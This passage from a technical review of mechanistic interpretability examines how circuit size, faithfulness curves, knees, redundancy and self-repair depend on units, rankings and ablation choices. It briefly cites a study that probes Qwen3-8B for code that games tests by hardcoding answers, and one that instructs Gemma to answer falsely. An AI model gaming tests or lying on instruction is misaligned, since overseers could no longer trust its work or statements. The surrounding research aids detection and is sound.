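They then pruned the weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 45 per cent of the weights raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats, removing 70 per cent raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07, which they round to 0.1. The full model does about 4.94 nats better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing 99 per cent, which leaves a number of weights roughly equal to the original parameter count, made the model much worse. Pruning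 by raw size instead of effectiveness did far worse at every density.

When Turner and colleagues plotted the effectiveness of the weights from "IN" to the output, they found no split into effective and ineffective ones. The values ran continuously over ten orders of magnitude and were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. The plot therefore doesn't support the inference that 15 to 30 per cent of the weights are the real circuitry and the rest are interference.

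A single bell curve of that sort is enough to produce a knee. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2.5, an invented figure that gives a similar spread, the top 1 per cent of weights hold 57 per cent of the total effect and the top 11 per cent hold about 89 per cent. The farthest-point method would put the knee at 11 per cent, although nothing distinguishes the weights just above that point from those just below it.

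The helpfulness measurements also make it hard to separate the weights that matter from the rest. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the top 2.43 per cent held 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent held 99 per cent. But 47.6 per cent of the weights had positive average helpfulness, though some of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. If that share is about right for the whole model, pruning 70 per cent of the weights must remove many that help a little, because only 30 per cent remain, even though losing them does little harm.

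Percentages can also make a set sound smaller than it is. Keeping 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights would leave about 8 million of them, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. So this model's behaviour is concentrated in a small share of its virtual weights but still depends on millions of them.

Turner and colleagues suspect that better scoring of these weights would not give a much sparser model, and that progress will come from choosing different units. The same computation can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. In studies of larger models, changing the units can move the knee substantially.

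### Neurons, features and the Llama result

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with SAE features in Pythia-70M on the verb-form task described earlier. They used four sentence types, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. They used gradients to estimate each unit's effect, kept the units above a threshold, and replaced the others with their average values.

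Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the removal sweep, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. These results suggested that the behaviour was concentrated in relatively few features but spread across many neurons.

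An SAE doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly, so Marks and colleagues let their circuits include the leftover error as a node. They acknowledge that counting an error node as equal to one neuron favours the features in the comparison, because each error node contains a whole vector of numbers. They also plotted curves without error nodes. Removing those for the MLPs and attention layers did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score a circuit could reach.

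The other detail is the meaning of "neuron". Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. Most people use it for an MLP's hidden units, which come one step before the MLP's output. Each hidden unit has its own activation, which passes through a nonlinear function. The MLP then multiplies each activation by a fixed vector and adds up the results to get its output, so one active hidden unit changes nearly every output coordinate. Keeping a hidden unit therefore preserves its whole contribution, whereas keeping a single output coordinate preserves only a small part of it, mixed with small parts of the contributions from all the other units.

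Arora and colleagues tested both kinds of unit in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four sentence types. For each type, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuits on 40 held-out pairs. One sentence in each pair had a singular subject and the other a plural one. They scored the circuits by the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms, so the S-shape of a probability curve can't explain the results.

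With the same model, task and ranking method, circuits made of MLP activations (the hidden units) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. A researcher who had tested only MLP outputs would have concluded that control was widely distributed. Arora and colleagues think the activations work better because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual units. Nothing in the architecture encourages this for the output coordinates.

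Even so, the SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than the MLP activations did. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the ranking. They had been using integrated gradients, the averaging technique behind EAP-IG, which can be noisy in deep models. They replaced it with a method called RelP, which works as follows:

- On each prompt, it freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each MLP at the values they take on that prompt. This makes the model close to linear for the purpose of computing gradients.
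- Where two signals multiply each other inside an MLP, it halves the gradient, because the effect would otherwise count twice.
- It scores each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the logit difference.

RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their set-up. Its simplifications affect only the ranking, because the sweeps ran on the unmodified model. Ranking with RelP gave the nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness mentioned earlier, with about 200 MLP neurons. So the knee moved twice for the same model, once when the unit changed and once when the ranking changed.

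Several checks support the result. When Arora and colleagues ranked units without the paired sentences, MLP activations still needed much smaller circuits than the alternatives. This remained true when they also set ablated units to zero instead of their averages. They report that tests on Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B support their conclusions too.

The 200 nodes may represent fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because one neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. The test also ablates only the kind of unit being counted. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running, so the nodes account only for what the MLPs contribute to the task. The test set is also a narrow sample of English grammar, with 40 pairs per sentence type, all built from templates.

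Arora and colleagues also ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, with up to 500,000 candidates per example. They needed around 100,000 edges to reach just over 80 per cent faithfulness, so the behaviour looks much less compact when we count connections instead of neurons.

RelP does not improve every sweep either. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are edges between whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP and plain edge attribution patching both had an average CMD (the distance from perfect faithfulness, where lower is better) of 0.08 in Llama 3.1. Random circuits scored 0.74. The choice of ranking seems to have mattered more for individual neurons than for these larger parts.

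These results undermine a general conclusion people might draw from the 1,500-neuron result in Pythia-70M, that behaviour is concentrated in a few features but spread across many neurons. The measurement itself still stands, since Arora and colleagues studied far larger models and didn't rerun it. They also suggest that newer MLP designs may favour sparser activations, in which case part of the difference would come from the models.

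### The same edge at different positions

A circuit can also hide differences between token positions. Most automatic methods for finding circuits treat an edge as a single unit across the whole prompt, so an edge in the circuit stays active at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, split each edge by position, which makes it possible to keep an edge at one token and ablate it at the rest. They also added the connections through which attention heads carry information between positions.

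The experiment used GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 41. It used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction arises because an ordinary circuit includes each of its edges at every position, so an edge that matters at only one token of a 12-token prompt also runs at 11 positions where it does nothing useful.

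Adding up scores over positions also distorts the ranking. An edge that scores 5 at one token and −5 at another gets a total of 0 and drops to the bottom, even though it has a strong effect at both. An edge that matters slightly everywhere can also be overrated, outranking one that is crucial at a single token. Haklay and colleagues measured the cancellation on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small by comparing a ranking that allowed it with one that didn't. Of the edges in the top 1 per cent, 17.1 per cent differed between the rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent when they applied the same method to different subsets of the data. The test for overrated edges gave similar numbers, 17.5 and 3.6 per cent.

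Splitting by position is straightforward when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divided each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and treated each span as one position. The choice of boundaries affected the curve. In the year task, a language model that proposed spans from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and the small circuits based on its spans were less faithful than those based on human-designed ones. When Haklay and colleagues also told the language model which tokens mattered most to GPT-2, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human designers had, and the difference in faithfulness largely disappeared.

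Position-aware circuits also did better on the indirect object task in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. These comparisons used the share of prompts on which the circuit's top token matched the full model's. A pass-or-fail measure like this can sharpen a bend, but it was used for both kinds of circuit, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference in their sizes.

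### Comparing the circuits of two models

The position of a knee depends on many choices, but it might still be possible to compare two models by keeping those choices fixed. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, did this with two versions of GPT-2 Small trained further on the same text. One had ordinary training, and the other, the robust model, had adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly perturbs the inputs to raise the model's loss and the model learns to keep its loss low despite the changes. Both versions got over 99 per cent of indirect object prompts right.

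Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges in each model by EAP-IG and tested circuits of 16 sizes on 200 prompts. The table gives the smallest size tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model has the smaller circuit therefore depends on the faithfulness required. The standard model's circuit is smaller at 70 per cent, the two are the same size at 80 and 85, and the robust model's is much smaller at 90 and 95. Elimadi argues that anything below 85 per cent isn't faithful enough to be called a circuit, and so gives most weight to the robust model's smaller circuits at high faithfulness.

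That advantage also appeared in all four adversarially trained versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a second pair of models trained on different text. The result at 70 per cent was less stable. The order reversed in the second pair, where the robust model needed 512 edges and the standard one needed 1,000.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Each circuit in the table has up to twice as many edges as the next smaller one tested, and a model could first reach the threshold at any size between the two. At 95 per cent, the standard model's circuit could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 16 times as large as the robust model's. The curves also don't rise steadily. The robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges, falls to 0.92 with 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 with 8,000. If every larger circuit also had to reach 95 per cent, the standard model would need 16,000 edges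 and the robust model 8,000, so the robust model's circuit would be half the size rather than an eighth.

Neither the knee nor the area under the curve shows whether a few components carry the behaviour. On a linear axis, the farthest-point method puts the knee at 1,000 edges in both models, although 2,000 edges is almost tied with it in the robust model. The shared knee hides the difference between the models at high faithfulness. On a logarithmic axis, the same method puts the standard model's knee at 32 edges, where faithfulness is at its lowest, about −1.08.

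Elimadi reports an area of 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, computed on a logarithmic axis where the maximum is about 10.4. That axis gives the step from 1 to 2 edges as much weight as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. On a linear axis, the faithfulness values Elimadi lists give areas of about 0.94 of the maximum for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, which reverses their order.

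### What makes a knee credible

The most direct check is to compare how much each component adds just before and just after the bend. In the concentrated toy model, the third component adds 0.1 to faithfulness and the fourth adds about 0.001, a hundredfold drop. In the model with smoothly shrinking contributions, the amount added drops by 5 per cent at the supposed knee. The ratio between the two contributions is the same whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. Measuring it requires small steps near the bend, so a coarse first sweep needs a follow-up that tests more sizes there.

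Claiming that the model has two kinds of component requires evidence about the components themselves. If there are two kinds, a histogram of the components' individual effects on a logarithmic scale should show a gap or two separate humps. If it shows one broad hump, as in the one-layer Anthropic model, any cut-off is chosen for convenience. Individual effects can mislead when components interact, so the histogram is stronger evidence when keep-only and removal sweeps bend at about the same K.

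The knee should also appear in both accuracy and logit difference, and on prompts that were not used for the ranking, since these choices don't change the model. If a second reasonable ranking puts the knee at five times as many components, the smaller figure is still informative, because one successful small set shows that a small set can carry the behaviour. A late knee is weaker evidence, since the ranking may have been poor or the units badly chosen, as the experiments on Llama showed. Random sets of the same size from the same layers provide a further comparison.

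An average over sentence types can conceal a shortfall that a separate curve for each type would show. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, averaged over four sentence types. When they examined one type closely, agreement across a relative clause, they chose a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The nodes were interpretable and seemed to form a sensible algorithm, but by that measure most of the behaviour was still missing.

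A count of components is meaningful only alongside its unit, the total available, and what the researcher left running. The Llama experiments give good support to the claim that about 200 of the model's MLP neurons, counted by position and with attention intact, are enough for agreement in these four sentence types. The broader claim that 200 neurons control agreement would also need tests on ordinary text and with attention ablated. When comparing models, researchers can avoid much of the trouble by fixing the faithfulness threshold before they see the curves and publishing the full list of values, as Elimadi did, so that others can try a different threshold.

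## Why does a curve level off or turn back?

After its knee, a curve can level off at the top or bottom of the measure's range, or at a score below or above the full model's. It can also turn back, so that intervening on more components has less effect. A plateau at either end of the range gives little information about the components added along it, because the score can't move any further in that direction.

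### The top and bottom of the range

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a removal sweep in which accuracy levelled off near its maximum. The sweep ablated SAE features that each respond to a particular name, and tested GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Ablating one feature lowered accuracy from 100 to 98.4 per cent, and ablating 15 left it at 98.4. The average logit difference fell from 3.60 with one feature ablated to 3.33 with 15, so the later features did have an effect. This average understates each feature's effect because it includes prompts with many other names. Ablating a feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when that feature's name was the correct answer, and hardly at all otherwise.

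The bottom of the range causes a different problem. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. Many of their prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style tests, and the model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. To make a counterfactual prompt, they kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". They scored circuits by normalised deviation faithfulness:

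NDF(*C*) = 1 − min(|*m*(*N*) − *m*(*C*)| / |*m*(*N*) − *m*(*N*′)|, 1)

Here, *m*(*N*) and *m*(*C*) are the scores of the full model and the circuit on the original question, and *m*(*N*′) is the full model's score on the counterfactual question. NDF is 1 when *m*(*C*) equals *m*(*N*), and 0 when *m*(*C*) is at least as far from *m*(*N*) as *m*(*N*′) is.

Wu and Barez needed about 200,000 edges, over half the model, to reach an average NDF of 0.6 when they ranked edges by EAP-IG on one question at a time. They then had another language model write nine paraphrases of each question, ranked the edges separately for each of the ten versions, and built a circuit of the same size from each ranking. When they kept the circuit with the highest NDF on the original question, they reached about 0.6 with only 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the model's edges. Picking the best of ten inflates the score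 somewhat, but the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

Wu and Barez also ablated each circuit and scored the rest of the model, which they call the complement. On the multiple-choice questions, the complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2 whichever method had found the circuit. Wu and Barez take these low scores as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But the complements of the plain EAP-IG circuits scored just as low, even though those circuits recovered much less of the behaviour on their own.

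A curve that stays at the floor doesn't show which method is better. If losing any five essential edges is enough to break the computation, a circuit that contains five of them and one that contains fifty will have equally low complement scores. Smaller removals that leave the score above the floor might separate the methods. Removing the same number of random edges would test whether the damage is specific to the circuit.

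The floor isn't zero here either, because random circuits also score about 0.1 to 0.2. Wu and Barez explain that the options alone lead the model to favour some answers, so on a few questions even a poor circuit comes close to the full model's score. Someone who assumed a floor of zero might mistake these scores for slight recovery.

Clipping the score at zero also hides the direction of the error, so two circuits that erred in opposite directions both have an NDF of 0. On one question, the full model scored −0.04, the counterfactual −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, so the circuit overshot the full model and had an ordinary faithfulness of 2.15. On another, the full model scored 0.96, the counterfactual 0.53 and the circuit −0.13, so the circuit favoured the wrong answers and had a faithfulness of −1.57.

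### Short of the full model's score

A keep-only sweep that counts every edge must end at 1, so if the curve plateaus below 1, the rest of the behaviour depends on edges ranked further down. Elimadi reports that the standard GPT-2 model's curve levels off after 85 to 90 per cent faithfulness, so reaching 95 per cent took about half the model's edges. The plateau is evidence that a fairly small set of edges recovers nearly nine-tenths of the score, but not that the remainder is noise.

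If the units in the sweep leave out part of the activation, the curve may never reach the full effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, trained to detect code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. The probe's average margin, a measure of how strongly it favours one verdict, was 3.84 on the original activations of Qwen3-8B but only 1.00, or 26 per cent of that, on the SAE's reconstruction. The other 2.84 came from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

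Ablating 50 features flipped 32.7 per cent of the probe's predictions when the probe read the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1 per cent when it read the original activation. As more features were ablated, the second figure peaked at 4.5 per cent and then returned to about 2. Ablating the features in a different order couldn't have helped much, because most of the signal wasn't in any of them. This sweep measured a probe's predictions, but the same limit applies to sweeps that measure the model's behaviour. Measuring how much of the relevant signal the SAE preserves would reveal the problem before the sweep.

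### Above the full model's score

A keep-only curve can stay above 1 until the set includes the components that work against the behaviour. A plateau above 1 shows that the set is sufficient for the task but is an incomplete account of the model, which performs worse than the set does alone.

Summary scores can reward overshooting. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives a case where both CPR and CMD, the area-based scores described earlier, rate a curve that rises late and overshoots as better than one that rises early. Removal sweeps have a similar problem because ablating a circuit can do more damage than ablating every candidate component. *Slaying the Hydra* caps the removal effect at the level of full ablation so that the extra damage doesn't improve a circuit's score.

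### Components that act on the same examples

A removal curve can also level off because the components affect the same prompts. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, ablated single coordinates of MLP outputs in Qwen2-7B-Instruct on arithmetic problems the model had solved before ablation. On one subset of problems, ablating one coordinate alone cut accuracy from 100 to 54 per cent, and ablating another alone cut it to 43. Ablating a group of 860 coordinates that included both cut it only to 39.

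The two single effects, 46 and 57 points, add up to more than the 100 points available. Sovrano and colleagues suggest treating a group's effect as the share of problems that at least one of its members flips. If the two coordinates flipped problems independently, together they would leave 0.54 × 0.43, or about 23 per cent, correct. The group left 39 per cent correct, so under this model the two must have flipped mostly the same problems. The subset had at most 64 problems, so the gap between the 43 per cent left by the stronger coordinate alone and the group's 39 per cent is only two or three problems.

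When components overlap like this, their order determines which of them look important. Whichever of the two coordinates comes first gets credit for the problems they share, and the other appears to add little.

Adding a component can sometimes undo a flip, which the model also rules out. Sovrano and colleagues looked for coordinates whose ablation corrected at least 20 per cent of wrong answers on one of two subsets. They found 168 by testing coordinates individually, but a search that started from large groups recovered only 11 of them. The effects of single coordinates can therefore disappear when researchers ablate many together.

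### A removal curve that turns back

The main experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows such a reversal within a single sweep. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They ranked the 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 by how closely each feature's direction lines up with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They also ranked the features separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one, measured as the average absolute gradient of the margin (the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False").

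The features near the top of both rankings were ablated cumulatively, in order of importance. The flip rate is the share of statements on which the model's answer changes.

| Shared features ablated | Flip rate | Average signed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 16 | 0.13 | not reported |
| 54 | 0.27 | not reported |
| 96 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 126 | 0.10 | 1.87 |

For comparison, features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent of answers, and random features flipped 1 per cent.

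Tiwari and colleagues attribute the fall after 96 features to low-ranked features with the opposite sign. Removing the earlier features mostly pushes the answer towards "False". In a test with 16 features and 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". If the last 30 features supported "False", removing them would push the answer back towards "True" and undo many of the flips. The ranking uses the absolute value of the gradient, so it can't distinguish features that support "True" from features that support "False".

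They also checked whether the ablation had broken the model. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False", and the average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8. At 96 features, the signed average was almost zero, so the model must have strongly favoured "True" on some statements and "False" on others. The appendix calls this quantity the probe's margin, but the main text describes it as the model's confidence in its answer, which fits the way it tracks the flip rate. Valid answers are weak evidence that the model is undamaged, since a broken model might answer "False" to everything. The return to the original answers is more convincing, because further damage would be unlikely to restore them.

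The account is plausible, but the size of the reversal suggests a further problem with the ranking. The first 96 features lowered the average margin by 2.18, or 0.023 each, while the last 30 raised it by 1.77, or 0.059 each. Features at the bottom of an importance ranking shouldn't have the larger average effect. The effects of some of the first 96 may have cancelled out. Another likely reason is that neither ranking takes account of how active a feature is. A feature with a small gradient can still have a large effect when ablated if its activation is high.

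Ablating the last 30 features alone would test the explanation. If they support "False" in the intact model, the margin should rise. If the margin doesn't rise, their effect probably depends on the earlier removals. The reversal also needs replication, because the repeats with different random seeds and held-out statements used sets of only 23 and 28 features. Tiwari and colleagues base their main claims on sets of at most 54 features, where the curve is still rising.

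A reversal may also have causes other than opposing features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network that reconstructs speech from brain recordings. They patched neuron activations from recordings of speech spoken aloud into runs on silently mimed speech. Reconstruction improved as they patched the first few neurons, then got worse as they added more. They conclude that transfer depends on a restricted set of neurons and that adding others causes interference. But patching a whole layer raised the correlation with the real speech from 0.57 to 0.95, so the curve must rise again before it reaches the full layer. Reconstruction may get worse in between because a mixture of activations from two recordings works less well than either complete set.

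The value of 0.95 is puzzling because replacing a whole layer should reproduce the network's output for the spoken recording, which scored only 0.75 in the baseline test. But even 0.75 would be well above the starting point.

A curve is guaranteed to improve steadily only under strict conditions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes it still passes after gaining more components. It proves that a test is monotonic when the allowed replacement activations include all those from the inputs under study, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed. An ordinary sweep tries only one replacement per prompt, so it has no such guarantee. Curves for single prompts are especially erratic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a poor circuit may happen to match the full model on one prompt,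 and a better circuit may then fail to match it.

### Why the ranking fails for large sets

Edge attribution patching assumes that effects are linear, which is why *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls it a first-order approximation. For a change of δᵢ in each component *i*, a more complete estimate of the change in the model's score is

Δ*m* ≈ Σᵢ *gᵢ*δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *hᵢⱼ*δᵢδⱼ

Here, *gᵢ* is the gradient for component *i*, and *hᵢⱼ* is how much that gradient shifts as component *j* changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first sum. Ablating each component separately also captures the terms with *i* = *j*, but not the interactions between different components. Ten components have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950, so interactions that hardly matter in a small set can dominate in a large one. For large changes, higher-order terms matter too.

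Interactions can reverse the sign of an effect. In an example from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), ablating the heads outside a circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. Scores from the unmodified model would show that these heads increase the logit difference, but they decrease it once the circuit is ablated.

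The error from adding up components' separate effects to predict their joint effect depends on which components are in the set as well as how many. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated eleven heads in GPT-2 Small, some of which act as backups for others. Their separate effects on the indirect object task added up to 0.67, but ablating them together lowered the task score by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect.

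A more precise estimate for each edge doesn't solve this. EAP-IG still assigns one fixed number to each edge, and Wu and Barez found that averaging its gradients over more points, up to 1,000, didn't produce better circuits. They attribute this to noisy gradients as well as to the method ignoring combined effects.

Re-ranking the components between removals can help. The researcher removes a small batch, recomputes the scores in the altered model, and uses them to choose the next batch. This catches components whose effect has grown or changed sign because of the earlier removals. ACDC uses the smallest possible batch, a single edge.

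But re-ranking doesn't measure interactions within each batch, and it can't recover a signal that the chosen units never contained. It may also miss pairs in which either component alone is enough to produce the behaviour, since both can have a gradient near zero until one is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear estimates completely fail to identify the edges in such pairs. The later scores are also computed on a model that has already lost many components. A component that matters in that model may do little in the intact one, so a re-ranked curve is better evidence of how few removals can break a behaviour than of which components normally produce it.

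## What can make a top-K curve flat?

Suppose a researcher ablates a model's 50 highest-ranked components and the score hardly changes. The natural conclusion is that those components don't matter for the behaviour, but six other explanations predict the same result:

- The intervention didn't change the components' activations.
- The measure couldn't move.
- K was too small, or each ablation changed its component too little.
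- The ranking put the wrong components at the top.
- The components are redundant, so others produce the behaviour without them.
- Later parts of the model repair the damage.

A removal sweep that covers every component ends with the fully ablated model, so its curve can stay flat to the end only if the ablation or the measure has failed. If a sweep stops earlier or covers only one kind of component, all seven explanations remain possible.

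### Ablations that change nothing

Elimadi ran into this problem while comparing the standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small. Elimadi zeroed each of the 100 SAE features with the highest attribution scores on the indirect object task and measured the KL divergence from the original output. An early version of the experiment zeroed the features only at the last token, where the model predicts the name. But the attribution scores were summed over four positions (the three names and the last token), and most of these features are active at the names. At the last token, 98 of the 100 were inactive, so zeroing them changed nothing. Elimadi then zeroed each feature wherever it was active among the four positions, which made all 100 testable.

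On the year-completion task, where features were ablated only at the last token, 14 to 21 of the top 100 features were inactive, depending on the model and the SAE. Elimadi reports these counts separately and excludes the inactive features from the averages. Counting them as zeros would have made the typical effect look smaller.

Elimadi used real ablations for this measurement because attribution patching, the usual gradient shortcut, can't work for KL divergence. Attribution patching estimates an ablation's effect from the slope of the measure at the unmodified model. KL divergence is zero there and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum and its slope is zero. The estimate is therefore zero for every component, whatever its true effect. For example, if two answers are equally likely and an ablation shifts the logit difference by 1, the KL divergence is about 0.12 nats, but the estimate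 is 0. The logit difference doesn't have a minimum at the unmodified model, so its slope is usually informative.

Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation that does work, as in the earlier sweep over GPT-2's name features.

### Too few components, or too small a change

In the even toy model described earlier, each component adds only 0.04 to the score. If the experiment can only detect changes of 0.2 or more, the removal curve looks flat until K = 5. A researcher who stopped at K = 4 would find no effect, even though every component contributes.

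An ablation also has a size, which researchers seldom report. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured it for single neurons on pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. They express the value *v* that replaces a neuron's activation as a dose:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

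Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and that its average over the dataset is 5. On the true statement, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which moves the neuron only a quarter of the way to its value on the false statement. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which moves it well past that value. On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. If the model's margin for the right answer changes in proportion to the dose, the average loss from zero ablation over both statements is only a third of the loss on the true one. Plotting true and false statements separately would show the larger effect. A more familiar version of this problem occurs in steering, where too small an α leaves the output unchanged.

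### Two components, when either is enough

Now suppose that components A and B can each produce the full score alone, and that the other 98 do nothing. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, as with the two interchangeable heads described earlier. Both have a single-ablation score of zero and tie with the other 98, so the ranking is effectively random.

The removal curve drops only when the ablated set contains both A and B. For a random set of K components, the probability of this is

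K(K − 1) / (100 × 99).

If two of a model's 100 components are interchangeable, a random set of K components includes both about 1 per cent of the time at K = 10 and 25 per cent at K = 50, and the chance doesn't reach a half until K = 71. If three were interchangeable, a random half of the model would include all three only 12 per cent of the time.

The researcher could have found the pair by ranking components differently, starting from the fully ablated model and restoring one component at a time. A and B would each get the full score, and the rest would get zero.

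The reverse happens when the behaviour needs both A and B. Ablating either one removes the whole score, so each has a single-ablation score of 100 per cent and the removal curve falls to zero at K = 1. But restoring either one alone to a fully ablated model does nothing. If a researcher ranked components by restoring them one at a time, A and B would tie with the irrelevant ones. The keep-only curve would then usually stay at zero for a long time, because even a random half of the model would contain both only 25 per cent of the time.

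Running both sweeps on the same set narrows down the possibilities:

| | Keeping only the set restores the behaviour | Keeping only the set restores little |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the set destroys the behaviour** | The set is enough, and nothing outside it can take its place. | The set contains something necessary that also needs components outside the set. General damage to the model can look the same. |
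| **Removing the set changes little** | Something outside the set can take its place, through redundancy or self-repair. An ablation that does nothing at all gives the same result. | The set has no detectable role. It may be irrelevant, or the ranking may have missed the important components. |

A set in the bottom-right cell may still be relevant. Suppose the behaviour needs either both A and C or both B and D. Removing A alone changes nothing because B and D still work, and keeping A alone restores nothing because C is missing.

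Making single-component scores more precise won't necessarily solve the redundancy problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. The difference appears only after the researcher removes the component that the backup replaces.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output in response to an ablation, unlike B in the redundancy example, which has the same output whether or not A is present. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays.

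They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they resample-ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change in response. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers, but in most layers it was smaller.

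In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70 per cent of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

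McGrath and colleagues also use a toy model to show that two mechanisms can produce a total effect of zero. In self-repair, a later part of the model supplies the missing signal once the component is removed. In erasure, a later part always cancels the component's output, so removing the component also removes the cancellation. A flat curve correctly suggests that the component didn't contribute to the answer in the erasure case, but it is misleading in the self-repair case, where the component produced the answer until the researcher removed it.

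In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose above its original value.

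Part of this effect needs no response from any head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. When nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE,

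where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling has offset more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. The type of ablation affects how often the scaling factor shrinks. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the factor shrank 91 per cent of the time under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and every time under zero ablation.

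### How much repair a removal sweep can hide

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured repair within a top-K sweep. They zeroed growing sets of retrieval heads, which copy the correct name on the indirect object task, in six Pythia models. They then split the fall in the logit difference exactly into four terms:

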